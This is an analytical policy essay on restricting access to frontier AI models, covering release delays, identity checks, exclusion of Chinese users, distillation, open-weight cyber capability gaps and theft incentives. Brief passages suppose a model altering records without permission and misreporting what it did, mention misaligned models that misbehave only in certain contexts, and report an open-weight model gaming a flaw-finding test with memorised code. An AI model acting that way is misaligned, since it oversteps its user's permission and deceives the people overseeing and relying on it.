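For a fault like Astra's, the reply is that she needed protection too, since the model might have altered records without asking her and then misreported what it had done. This reply fails when the danger is misuse, but supporters of open access have a better answer, which is to filter requests instead of halting the model. Suppose users send a model a million requests a day, and its classifiers wrongly block 5% of them. Fifty thousand harmless requests go to a weaker model and the other 950,000 go through, whereas a complete halt would block all one million.

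People who defend computer systems lose the most from equal terms, because neither form gives them a head start over attackers. Anthropic wants equal rules for developers but still uses a vetted tier for Mythos, which suggests that it considers that head start worth keeping.

### Companies that do not join

A voluntary pause binds only the companies that adopt it. While Anthropic was preparing its delay, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's plan.

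Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by acting selfishly but both end up worse off. Suppose two companies each have a model that needs two more months of safety work. The numbers below are their gains, with company A's first.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
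| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases now** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gains 4 by releasing now and only 3 by waiting. If B releases now, A gains 1 by doing the same and nothing by waiting. So releasing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both companies release and gain 1 each, although they would have gained 3 each if both had waited.

A law can change this. If the government fines any company 2 for releasing early, A would gain 2 by releasing while B waits, or lose 1 if both release. Waiting is therefore better for A whatever B does. This is the basic argument for a rule that covers every developer. However, the fine works only on companies the government can reach, so a foreign competitor can still release early and take the customers.

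*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads a domestic competitor by three months, it could lose almost half of that lead in a six-week delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind American ones, and six weeks is about 12% to 23% of that gap. A single delay is therefore a greater risk to an American company's lead over domestic competitors than to its lead over Chinese ones, which strengthens the case for starting with a domestic law.

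Repeated delays are harder to defend on these grounds. Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to help build the next one. If Chinese companies didn't adopt the same rule, the American lead could shrink with each generation of models. Amodei would use export controls and measures against distillation to slow China, so his general rule depends partly on excluding a rival. Graylin and Rosenwasser would instead cooperate with China where the two countries have a shared interest. For now, President Trump has rejected a slowdown, which leaves American companies with voluntary measures.

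### Who still has the model

A model withheld from "everyone" usually remains available to its developer. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but sets "an extremely high bar" when it ships them to users, as Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, expects research to continue at much the same speed while companies withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

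This matters most when the danger comes from the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes catastrophic harm from customers' use as less likely than harm from Anthropic's own use, at least for misbehaviour that the company already knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. If this is right, keeping a misaligned model from the public addresses the smaller part of the danger. It may also widen the developer's lead over everyone else, because its researchers can use the model to build a better one.

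Amodei proposes restricting the developer as well, through a law that would let regulators block internal training and use. Anthropic's 14-day wait is an early version of this, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) points out that it is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for others. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 120 days. With a 14-day wait, it can still use each model for 106 days to help build the next. A 90-day wait would leave only 30. The company could use older models during the wait, and Anthropic lets staff use the new one for safety and security research once it has approved the model for internal use.

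Outsiders need a way to check that a company follows such a rule. Amodei proposes independent evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this access, but thezvi writes that neither has fully provided it, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Without full access, evaluators may not be able to tell whether staff are using a model the company is supposed to withhold.

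Governments are harder to restrict. Officials who receive a model early, as Anthropic has promised its US government partners, could keep using it even if a regulator blocks its release. Amodei's principles apply to companies and might not stop an intelligence agency from doing this.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further with a bill to ban building AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If companies and agencies obeyed it, a ban would come closest to treating everyone alike, because nobody would have the model. But an American law would not bind foreign developers, and Amodei opposes even a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build such systems first.

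## Whether a provider can tell excluded users from the rest

A developer that excludes Chinese companies, or keeps its best model for vetted defenders, has to keep checking who its users are, which it would never need to do if it offered everyone the same terms. The quality of those checks determines who actually loses access.

### What each check establishes

A provider could use six kinds of check to enforce a rule like Anthropic's, which excludes people in unsupported regions and any company controlled from those regions.

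| Check | What it establishes | Cost | Whom it wrongly blocks | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where a connection appears to come from | Almost nothing | Someone in Paris whose employer routes traffic through Hong Kong | People who hide their location, and Chinese-owned offices abroad |
| Payment details | Which country issued the card or account | Little, but free users have none | A recent migrant who still uses a card from home | Excluded users with a foreign card |
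| Identity document | That a real person holds the document | A few minutes per user, and some privacy | People without a valid physical document | Eligible people who work for an excluded company |
| Nationality | Citizenship, but not residence | A passport check, and often immigration papers | A Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand | A French engineer at a Chinese-owned company |
| Employer | Which organisation the user works for | Little where there is a contract | Former staff of an excluded company, if records are old | Staff who use personal accounts |
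| Corporate ownership | Who controls the customer | Hours of staff time per company | Companies that cannot document a complicated structure | Companies that conceal their owners |

Location and payment checks are easy to run because the provider already has the data, but neither is reliable. In October 2026, users in Hong Kong, which Anthropic does not support, reported a wave of account closures. CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, says one user received a notice citing "suspicious signals". These users had apparently passed both checks, and Anthropic found them later by other means.

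An identity document gives the provider more information, though often not the information it needs. *Identity verification on Claude*, from Anthropic, lists a passport, a national identity card or a driving licence as acceptable, and a live selfie may also be required. A Chinese student in Ohio and her American neighbour can both hold an Ohio driving licence, so the licence doesn't show which of them is a foreign national. A passport shows citizenship but not where the holder lives, and Anthropic's rule for individuals depends on where they live.

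Anthropic says a check typically takes under five minutes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. At five minutes each, checks for 50 million users would take about 4.2 million hours. Users also have to trust Persona, the outside company that collects and holds the documents and selfies for Anthropic.

### Identity checks since June 2026

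Anthropic began asking some users for documents in April 2026, and a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July covers these requests. ConductAtlas records that the company published the policy on 8 June, four days before the export order, so it was not a response to that order. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), an Anthropic spokesman said the checks would apply only to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal.

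The State of AI reports that the July checks cover the Free, Pro and Max plans but exempt Team, Enterprise and API customers. Anthropic's help page also describes a check for organisations, which must provide their legal name, address and registration number. These details show that a company exists, but not who owns it.

Some ChatGPT users also received requests for a document and a live selfie in June. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) explains that OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour and asks for proof of age when it mistakes an adult for a minor. OpenAI learns only that the person is an adult, so this check would not help it enforce a restriction on foreigners.

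To use OpenAI's most sensitive cyber abilities, individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber must pass a government ID check and, since 1 September 2026, sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey makes it harder for someone else to take over a vetted member's account. Members without a passkey keep ordinary ChatGPT access.

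An older OpenAI check is close to a nationality test. Since April 2025, organisations that want certain advanced models have had to provide an ID from a country OpenAI supports (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). A founder who has moved to Berlin from an unsupported country would need a German ID, or a colleague with an acceptable one.

Anthropic's checks appear to have blocked people its rules allow. In October, a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa said he lost his paid account immediately after uploading his passport. New Zealand is a supported country, and Anthropic's published policy does not mention nationality. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports similar complaints from Russians in Georgia and Armenia. According to the article, the closures affected people who had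 left Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere. Anthropic may treat a passport as evidence of where someone lives when it has no better evidence. It had not commented on the complaints, so the cause is unconfirmed.

Chinese passport holders reported mixed results. One passed a check on 31 October but lost their account after a second review on 12 November, the day an updated policy took effect. Others kept their access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* notes that Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by then. Outsiders therefore can't calculate an error rate. Social media posts are a poor substitute because people who pass a check have little reason to write about it.

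### Why most of the people blocked may be eligible

Even a fairly accurate check can block more eligible users than excluded ones. Suppose a service has 50 million accounts and a rule excludes 2% of them. If the provider checks every account, catches 90% of the excluded users and wrongly blocks 3% of the rest, it will block 900,000 excluded users and 1.47 million eligible ones.

| | Excluded accounts | Eligible accounts |
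|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 49,000,000 |
| Blocked | 900,000 | 1,470,000 |
| Still open | 100,000 | 47,530,000 |

About 62% of the blocked accounts belong to eligible users. The check is much more likely to block an excluded user than an eligible one, but there are 49 times as many eligible users. If all 1.47 million wrongly blocked users appealed and each appeal took ten minutes to review, the work would take 245,000 hours, or about a year for 120 people.

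This is a good reason to ask for documents only when something else about an account looks suspicious. Suppose the provider first screens accounts by location and payment details, and the screen flags 80% of excluded accounts and 4% of eligible ones. Only 2.76 million accounts then need the document check. If that check has the same error rates as before, it blocks 720,000 excluded accounts and 58,800 eligible ones. But the provider misses 280,000 excluded accounts instead of 100,000.

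The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the two checks tend to be wrong about the same people. A Russian in New Zealand who still pays with a Russian card could look suspicious on the first check and fail the second.

The harm from a mistake also depends on what the blocked user loses. Someone who wrongly fails OpenAI's vetting for cyber access can still use the ordinary model, whereas someone who wrongly fails a check under an exclusion rule may lose their whole account. A tiered system can therefore tolerate more wrongful rejections. It also needs to check only the people who apply for the upper tier.

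Checks may also deter people who would pass them. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that broad requirements to identify AI customers would threaten privacy and discourage speech. Cato also thinks companies might avoid cybersecurity work if routine projects brought extra scrutiny, leaving fewer people to improve defences. It would first try tougher penalties for cybercrime and better-funded enforcement. But it accepts that identity checks may make sense for early access to the most advanced systems in critical areas, which is roughly what Project Glasswing offers.

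### Why companies are easier to check than their staff

A provider can afford to investigate who owns a large customer. For a contract worth $5 million a year, a few days of a lawyer's time is a minor expense, and the customer has a strong incentive to provide its records. The biggest targets are also easy to recognise. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that the 2025 ownership rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

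The same investigation is not worth doing for a two-person firm that pays $40 a month. The firm's registration number may lead to a list of shareholders, but if one of them is a holding company abroad, the provider has to search another country's records as well. An ownership rule is therefore likely to be less accurate for small, newly formed customers than for large ones.

Nationality is much harder to check, even for a large customer. The provider deals with the company, not its staff, so it would have to ask the company to sort employees by citizenship and immigration status, update the list as people join and leave, and keep excluded employees from using any tool connected to the model. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to map which users, business units and jurisdictions had access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Many companies would first have had to find out which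 of their systems used the models.

Software agents make excluded users even harder to identify. If an agent sends a request overnight for a job that an Indian engineer designed and an American manager approved, it is unclear whose nationality should count.

A provider knows even less about users who reach its models through cloud resellers, companies that sell access on their own platforms, because the reseller holds the account and billing records. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI says that on such platforms it can see less directly who the user is, what environment they are working in and what a request is for, and that it may limit access to its more permissive cyber models there.

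A model provider could require resellers to check who owns their customers, much as BIS expects chip suppliers to obtain records of a data centre's customer checks. This could work reasonably well for an ownership rule, since each company in the chain has to identify only the next one, but a nationality rule would require checking every individual user at the end of the chain.

### How liability decides whether the service stays open

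A provider whose check misses some excluded users may lose more in fines than it earns by staying open. In the same illustration, suppose each eligible account earns the provider $10 while the restriction lasts, and the government fines the provider $5,000 for every excluded user who gets through. The 47.53 million eligible accounts that remain open bring in $475.3 million, but the 100,000 misses cost $500 million, so the provider does better by shutting the service.

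Three changes to the rule could reverse that decision, even with the fine still at $5,000. The numbers of misses are again invented.

| Rule | Misses that lead to a fine | Total fines |
|---|---|---|
| The provider is liable for every miss at once | 100,000 | $500 million |
| It is liable only for users it had reason to suspect | 2,000 | $10 million |
| It is liable only for users above a volume threshold | 500 | $2.5 million |
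| It is liable for every miss, but only after a grace period in which it improves its check to catch 99% | 10,000 | $50 million |

The June order made Anthropic liable at once for any foreign user, and the company shut the models off for everyone. The November rule on rented chips has a knowledge standard, a volume threshold and a 90-day grace period, so a data centre that has made reasonable checks can stay open even if a few customers turn out to be Chinese-owned.

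A knowledge standard needs careful drafting to protect a service with millions of users. Under the EAR, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. A provider with 50 million accounts can be almost certain that some excluded users have got past its checks, even without reason to suspect any particular account. If a regulator treated that general awareness as knowledge, the provider would again be liable for every excluded user it missed. BIS reduces this risk for chip suppliers by describing the records they should keep. A rule on hosted models would need to specify which checks are sufficient.

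Volume thresholds make sense only when the danger grows with use. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that letting a restricted company rent a few hundred chips does little harm. Distillation also takes many queries. But a cyberattack might depend on only a few answers, so a threshold high enough to spare ordinary users could let through the use that worried officials in June.

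A grace period also has a drawback, because excluded users keep their access while the provider builds its checks. If officials believe an attack is days away, they may prefer a complete shutdown to 90 more days of access.

### How much gets through

Excluded users have repeatedly gained access to Claude, as in the suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that actors of every type the company investigated have since adopted that campaign's way of working. One of them, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, so a location rule should have kept the group out.

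The best figures on leakage concern distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

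This averages only about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. A volume threshold applied to single accounts could therefore miss most of the activity. To catch it, the provider would have to add up usage across linked accounts, as BIS adds up linked data centres.

The 100,000 accounts the illustrative check misses are also about four times as many as these three developers used in total. A provider could catch the great majority of excluded users and still leave more than enough accounts open for a well-organised company to copy its model.

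By September, Anthropic was accusing seven China-based laboratories, according to a news report carried by radio station WDEZ. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) names Moonshot and DeepSeek among them. The September report covers December 2025 to August 2026, so it may count some of the same activity as the February report.

These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions. The company says it has high confidence in them and that industry partners corroborated some, but it has also used the campaigns to argue for chip controls it already supported. Independent reporting supports the broader point that its exclusion of China didn't fully work. Osawa writes in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Chinese businesses, including large technology companies, had kept using Claude despite the restrictions. A co-founder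 of a Beijing start-up lost access the week Anthropic introduced its ID policy, though he didn't know whether the policy was the reason.

The exclusion still gives Anthropic grounds to close accounts that Chinese developers open under their own names. Without it, Anthropic would first have to catch them breaking another term of service, for instance by distilling Claude. Some excluded users presumably give up or use Claude less, but nobody has published an estimate of how many.

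Leakage may also be lower for the most capable models. Anthropic's September report describes no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one distillation case. That could mean their safeguards and access limits work, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about two months of the period covered, and the report presents notable cases rather than a full count.

### Foreign staff inside the laboratories

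A laboratory can determine its employees' nationalities from their employment records. Deciding what to do with that information is harder, because so many of the people who build American models come from abroad, especially China. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites figures showing that 38% of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China, and that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions.

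Administration officials considered barring foreign staff from frontier models, according to a report in The Information that Just Security cites. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

US employment law limits how far a laboratory can exclude workers by citizenship on its own initiative. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally bars employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) don't treat these groups as foreign persons. A laboratory that restricts controlled work to people who aren't "foreign persons" can therefore usually comply with both laws, but one that hires only US citizens to be safe may violate the Act. The Act allows such discrimination where another law or a government contract requires it. It doesn't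 protect employees on work visas from discrimination by citizenship status, although federal law also bars discrimination by national origin.

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act similarly prohibits businesses from discriminating against customers by citizenship or immigration status, except where federal law requires it. A provider there would take a legal risk by excluding foreign nationals in the state without a federal order.

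Just Security proposes vetting staff according to the damage they could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government restriction lists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests on cyberattacks and weapons would face a closer review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face the strictest vetting, with continuing checks.

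The Just Security proposal adapts technology control plans, which defence and semiconductor companies have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access. In those industries, a company can record who opened which file. An AI model can generate controlled information that was never in a file, so under the proposal laboratories would log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

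Counterintelligence checks are difficult for a private employer. If a California company pays an outside firm to investigate an employee, state law requires the company to explain the inquiry, get the employee's written permission and offer a copy of the report, which could alert a spy. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic order directed national security agencies to help AI companies secure their models, including by helping with vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the laboratory only a recommendation on access.

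Some staff would still need a licence. Each application covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work until BIS decides. The EAR exempt some releases of technology to citizens of partner countries, but have no comparable exemption for Chinese citizens. The separate rules on military technology are stricter, because the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. A laboratory also can't always predict when a model's answer will fall under those rules. Just Security proposes keeping Chinese staff out of certain weapons-related tests while letting them keep working on the models.

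## Whether an excluded rival goes without

A provider that caught every excluded account would still achieve little if the people behind them could get an equally good model elsewhere. A rival with its own laboratories can build one. Anyone, including a criminal group with no laboratory, can download an open-weight model. A capable intelligence service can try to steal the weights of the model it was refused.

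For China, building a substitute model and downloading one overlap, because Chinese companies now publish the best open-weight models. When the Beijing company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, releases a new model in its GLM series, both Chinese military intelligence and a Russian ransomware gang can use it. The gap between closed and open-weight models therefore roughly measures how much capability an exclusion denies. This gap may overstate the effect on China, since a Chinese developer could have a better model in-house than any it has published.

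### How Kimi K3 compared with the best closed models

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how well Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It measures how far the model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete.

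| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

The American ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

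That difference in reliability matters less if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 65% (1 − 0.9^10). In a real company, though, failed attempts may alert the security staff. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

The evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The table therefore compares a model that anyone can download with versions of American models that ordinary customers can't get. Someone who evaded Anthropic's checks and opened a Fable 5 account would still face classifiers that block exploit development, and might find Kimi K3 more useful despite its lower scores. Excluding attackers from a well-guarded public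 model may therefore deny them little, while keeping them away from Mythos 5, or from the weights of either model, denies them much more.

### From scores to months

Researchers often express the gap as a lag, meaning how long ago the best closed models reached the abilities that open-weight models have now. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

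AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cyber abilities, down from six to ten in AISI's internal tests of models from 2025. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated network, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such simulations.

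Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. CAISI estimates its lag at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry estimates six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks.

Whether a substitute for Anthropic's restricted models has already arrived depends on which estimate of the lag is right. Mythos Preview, which Glasswing members had been using since April, was four months old when GLM-5.3 came out. CAISI's estimate implies that the two models are roughly equal, while Epoch's implies that GLM-5.3 is level with models from January or February. Anthropic's own tests support CAISI's shorter lag. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced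 complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic had an interest in showing that a Chinese open-weight model was dangerous, but less interest in showing that it nearly matched Anthropic's own model.

The security firm Irregular found a larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Closed models do this too, so it doesn't necessarily distort the comparison between open and closed models, but a model would have less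 remembered code to draw on when attacking software whose code was never public.

Lag estimates based on public benchmarks may also be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months could really be nearly eight. The post also notes that the private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open-weight models for these tests may run them badly.

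A gap in scores can look very different from a gap in months. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence said the leading Chinese models were 3% behind their American rivals, down from 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). The 3% figure compares DeepSeek's 81.1 with Anthropic's 83.4 on one general benchmark, LiveBench. It doesn't show how long DeepSeek would need to close that 2.3-point gap or how well its model would perform at cyberattacks.

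### What a few months can buy

If a developer withholds a new capability from a rival and a substitute appears L months later, the exclusion has delayed the rival on that capability by at most about L months. The delay is shorter if the rival got some access through fraudulent accounts in the meantime.

Such a head start helps defenders even when their repairs take longer than L. If L is five months and defenders need six months to fix a set of flaws and get the fixes installed everywhere, the last machines are exposed for one month instead of six.

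Members of Project Glasswing had a little over four months before GLM-5.3, and in that time they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026). Flaws also have to be fixed after they are found. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told a congressional commission in April that software maintainers were already receiving more AI-reported flaws than they could handle, and that some had closed the programmes that pay outsiders for finding them (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026).

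Lohn also warned that attackers can study a published fix to discover the flaw it repairs, then attack everyone who hasn't installed it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar October 2026 experiment on the Firefox browser, whose developers publish security fixes in their code before users receive them. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A rival therefore doesn't need a model as good as Mythos to benefit from the flaws Mythos finds, and some of the head start disappears as soon as defenders publish their repairs.

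Exclusion is less suited to keeping a lasting lead, because the rival's delay doesn't accumulate. If L stays at five months, a rival excluded for three years is still only five months behind. That lead matters if something decisive can happen within five months, or if the leader can use its best model to build the next one faster and so increase L.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes talking to people in Washington who wanted the United States to get further ahead of China before slowing its own AI development. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. She concluded from US policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

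### When the lag is a poor guide

The calculation depends on the next lag being similar to the last one. AISI cautions that its figure doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. China Books Review's *Before parity* cites a forecast by Anthropic's founder that Chinese and open-source developers would need six to 12 months to replicate Mythos. Z.ai came close in under five months, judging by the ExploitBench results.

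More recent reports suggest the gap is widening. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* said it could reach nine months, as data centres in Asia stop renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers get better at blocking distillation. It cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, published in December, puts China's general lag at six and a half months.

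The estimates from the summer describe Chinese companies that could still rent American chips and copy American models' answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a November report that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from those models. If so, the lag depends partly on the restrictions themselves. An exclusion that stopped the copying might delay a rival longer than the measured lag suggests, because the rival would need longer to build a substitute.

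A rival with a substitute may still lack the computing power to use it widely. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 2,800 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A hacking group could rent that many, and a restricted company could rent enough for 21 copies while staying under the 758-chip limit in the November rule.

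Serving hundreds of millions of people, or running thousands of experiments to build a better model, takes far more computing power than a single cyberattack. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. A shortage of chips may therefore slow China's use of AI across its economy but do little to stop a single cyberattack. The substitute model may even be cheaper for an attacker. AISI estimates that one long attempt to attack its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either of the Claude models that GLM-5.2 matched.

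### Decisive time or faster substitution

People who favour denial tend to think that even a short lead is valuable. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". On this view, a lead of a few months could determine who first builds a system that can improve itself, or who first finds the flaws in a power grid.

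Graylin and Rosenwasser think denial has shortened the lead it was meant to protect. They argue that chip controls pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They also point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order, advertising access without borders.

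This evidence is weaker than it looks. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, so the order could have affected only the timing and marketing of the release. Customers who had not lost access to any model were also switching to Chinese ones. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, and attributes this to their cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customisation. Lohn adds that companies can run them on their own servers, without sending sensitive data to an American AI developer.

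Beijing already blocks American AI services, so Chinese developers did not need an American exclusion to protect them from competition at home. Denying hosted access has probably done little to speed up China's own models. It may do more to change what customers in other countries buy, especially when they lose access without warning, as they did in June.

### Whether withholding a model invites theft

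In his testimony, Lohn argued that withholding Mythos gave China an extra reason to steal it, since China had no other way to learn what the model could do. He also thought that Anthropic's list of thousands of unrepaired flaws made the company a more attractive target.

A thief compares the stolen weights with the best alternative available. Suppose the weights are worth 100 to a rival government, hosted access is worth 60 and the best open-weight model is worth 50. Theft then gains the rival 40 if it can buy hosted access and 50 if the developer excludes it. If the best open-weight model were worth only 20, theft would gain the excluded rival 80. The motive to steal is therefore strongest when exclusion works best, leaving the rival with only a poor alternative. *Before parity* similarly predicts that sabotage will become more tempting to China the further behind it believes itself to be.

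Still, the first number in this example is 40 rather than zero because an intelligence service would want the weights even if Anthropic sold Mythos to everyone. Unlike hosted access, weights let their holder remove the safeguards, hide its activity from the developer and keep using the model in a war. Curiosity about the model's abilities is probably a small part of the motive, particularly as AISI had already published its evaluation of Mythos.

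Lohn called China's incentives mixed. Its government fears depending on foreign technology that someone could cut off or that might contain hidden triggers. He also thinks Chinese companies care more about spreading cheap, adequate models than about having the best one. His examples of China acquiring American AI include recruiting researchers, smuggling chips and training on American models' outputs, but not stealing a frontier model's weights.

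A stolen model also loses its value quickly. If an open-weight model will match it in five months, the theft saves the thief about five months, the same lead the exclusion was meant to give the developer.

Lohn supported giving defenders early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, but did not conclude that Anthropic should sell it to China. He wanted mandatory security standards for large AI developers, many of which have little experience of sophisticated espionage. He also urged Congress to demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before giving them public support. *Before parity* proposes letting a few important Chinese companies have their own code tested with Mythos, in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests and cap use. The companies could then repair their software without receiving the model's weights, and a spy agency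 that wanted the model for attacks would gain little.

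## How the scope of a restriction works as a signal

An exclusion that delays a rival by only a few months can still change what the rival believes about the country that imposed it. Beijing may tolerate a restriction, or even adopt a similar one, if it concludes that Washington wants to limit dangerous uses of AI, but it has more reason to retaliate if it concludes that Washington wants to keep China weak. Beijing can't observe American motives, so it has to infer them from what the United States restricts and for whom.

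### Why words alone prove little

Washington could tell Beijing that it is worried about misuse. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making it. A government that wanted to hold China back would say the same thing, so the statement gives Beijing little reason to change its mind.

A costly signal is an act that a sender with other intentions would lose too much by taking. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that the loss has to fall on a dishonest sender, and that an honest one might lose nothing.

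Suppose a government's only motive is to hold a rival back, which it values at 50. Banning the rival's companies from a model costs it 5 in lost sales, and withdrawing the model from everyone, including its own citizens, costs 60. It therefore gains 45 from the narrow ban and loses 10 from the broad one. A second government worries about misuse by anyone, and values the narrow ban at 20 and the broad one at 80. After the same costs, it gains 15 from the narrow ban and 20 from the broad one. Only the second government would choose the broad ban, so that choice is a costly signal of concern about misuse.

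If the broad ban cost only 40, the hostile government would have a net gain of 10. It might then use the broad ban to disguise its hostility, if retaliation against the narrow ban would cost it more than 35.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Political scientists usually follow *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) in dividing costly signals into two types. A leader ties her hands by creating a penalty, such as voters' anger, that she will suffer only if she breaks her word. She sinks costs by paying up front, for example to mobilise troops.

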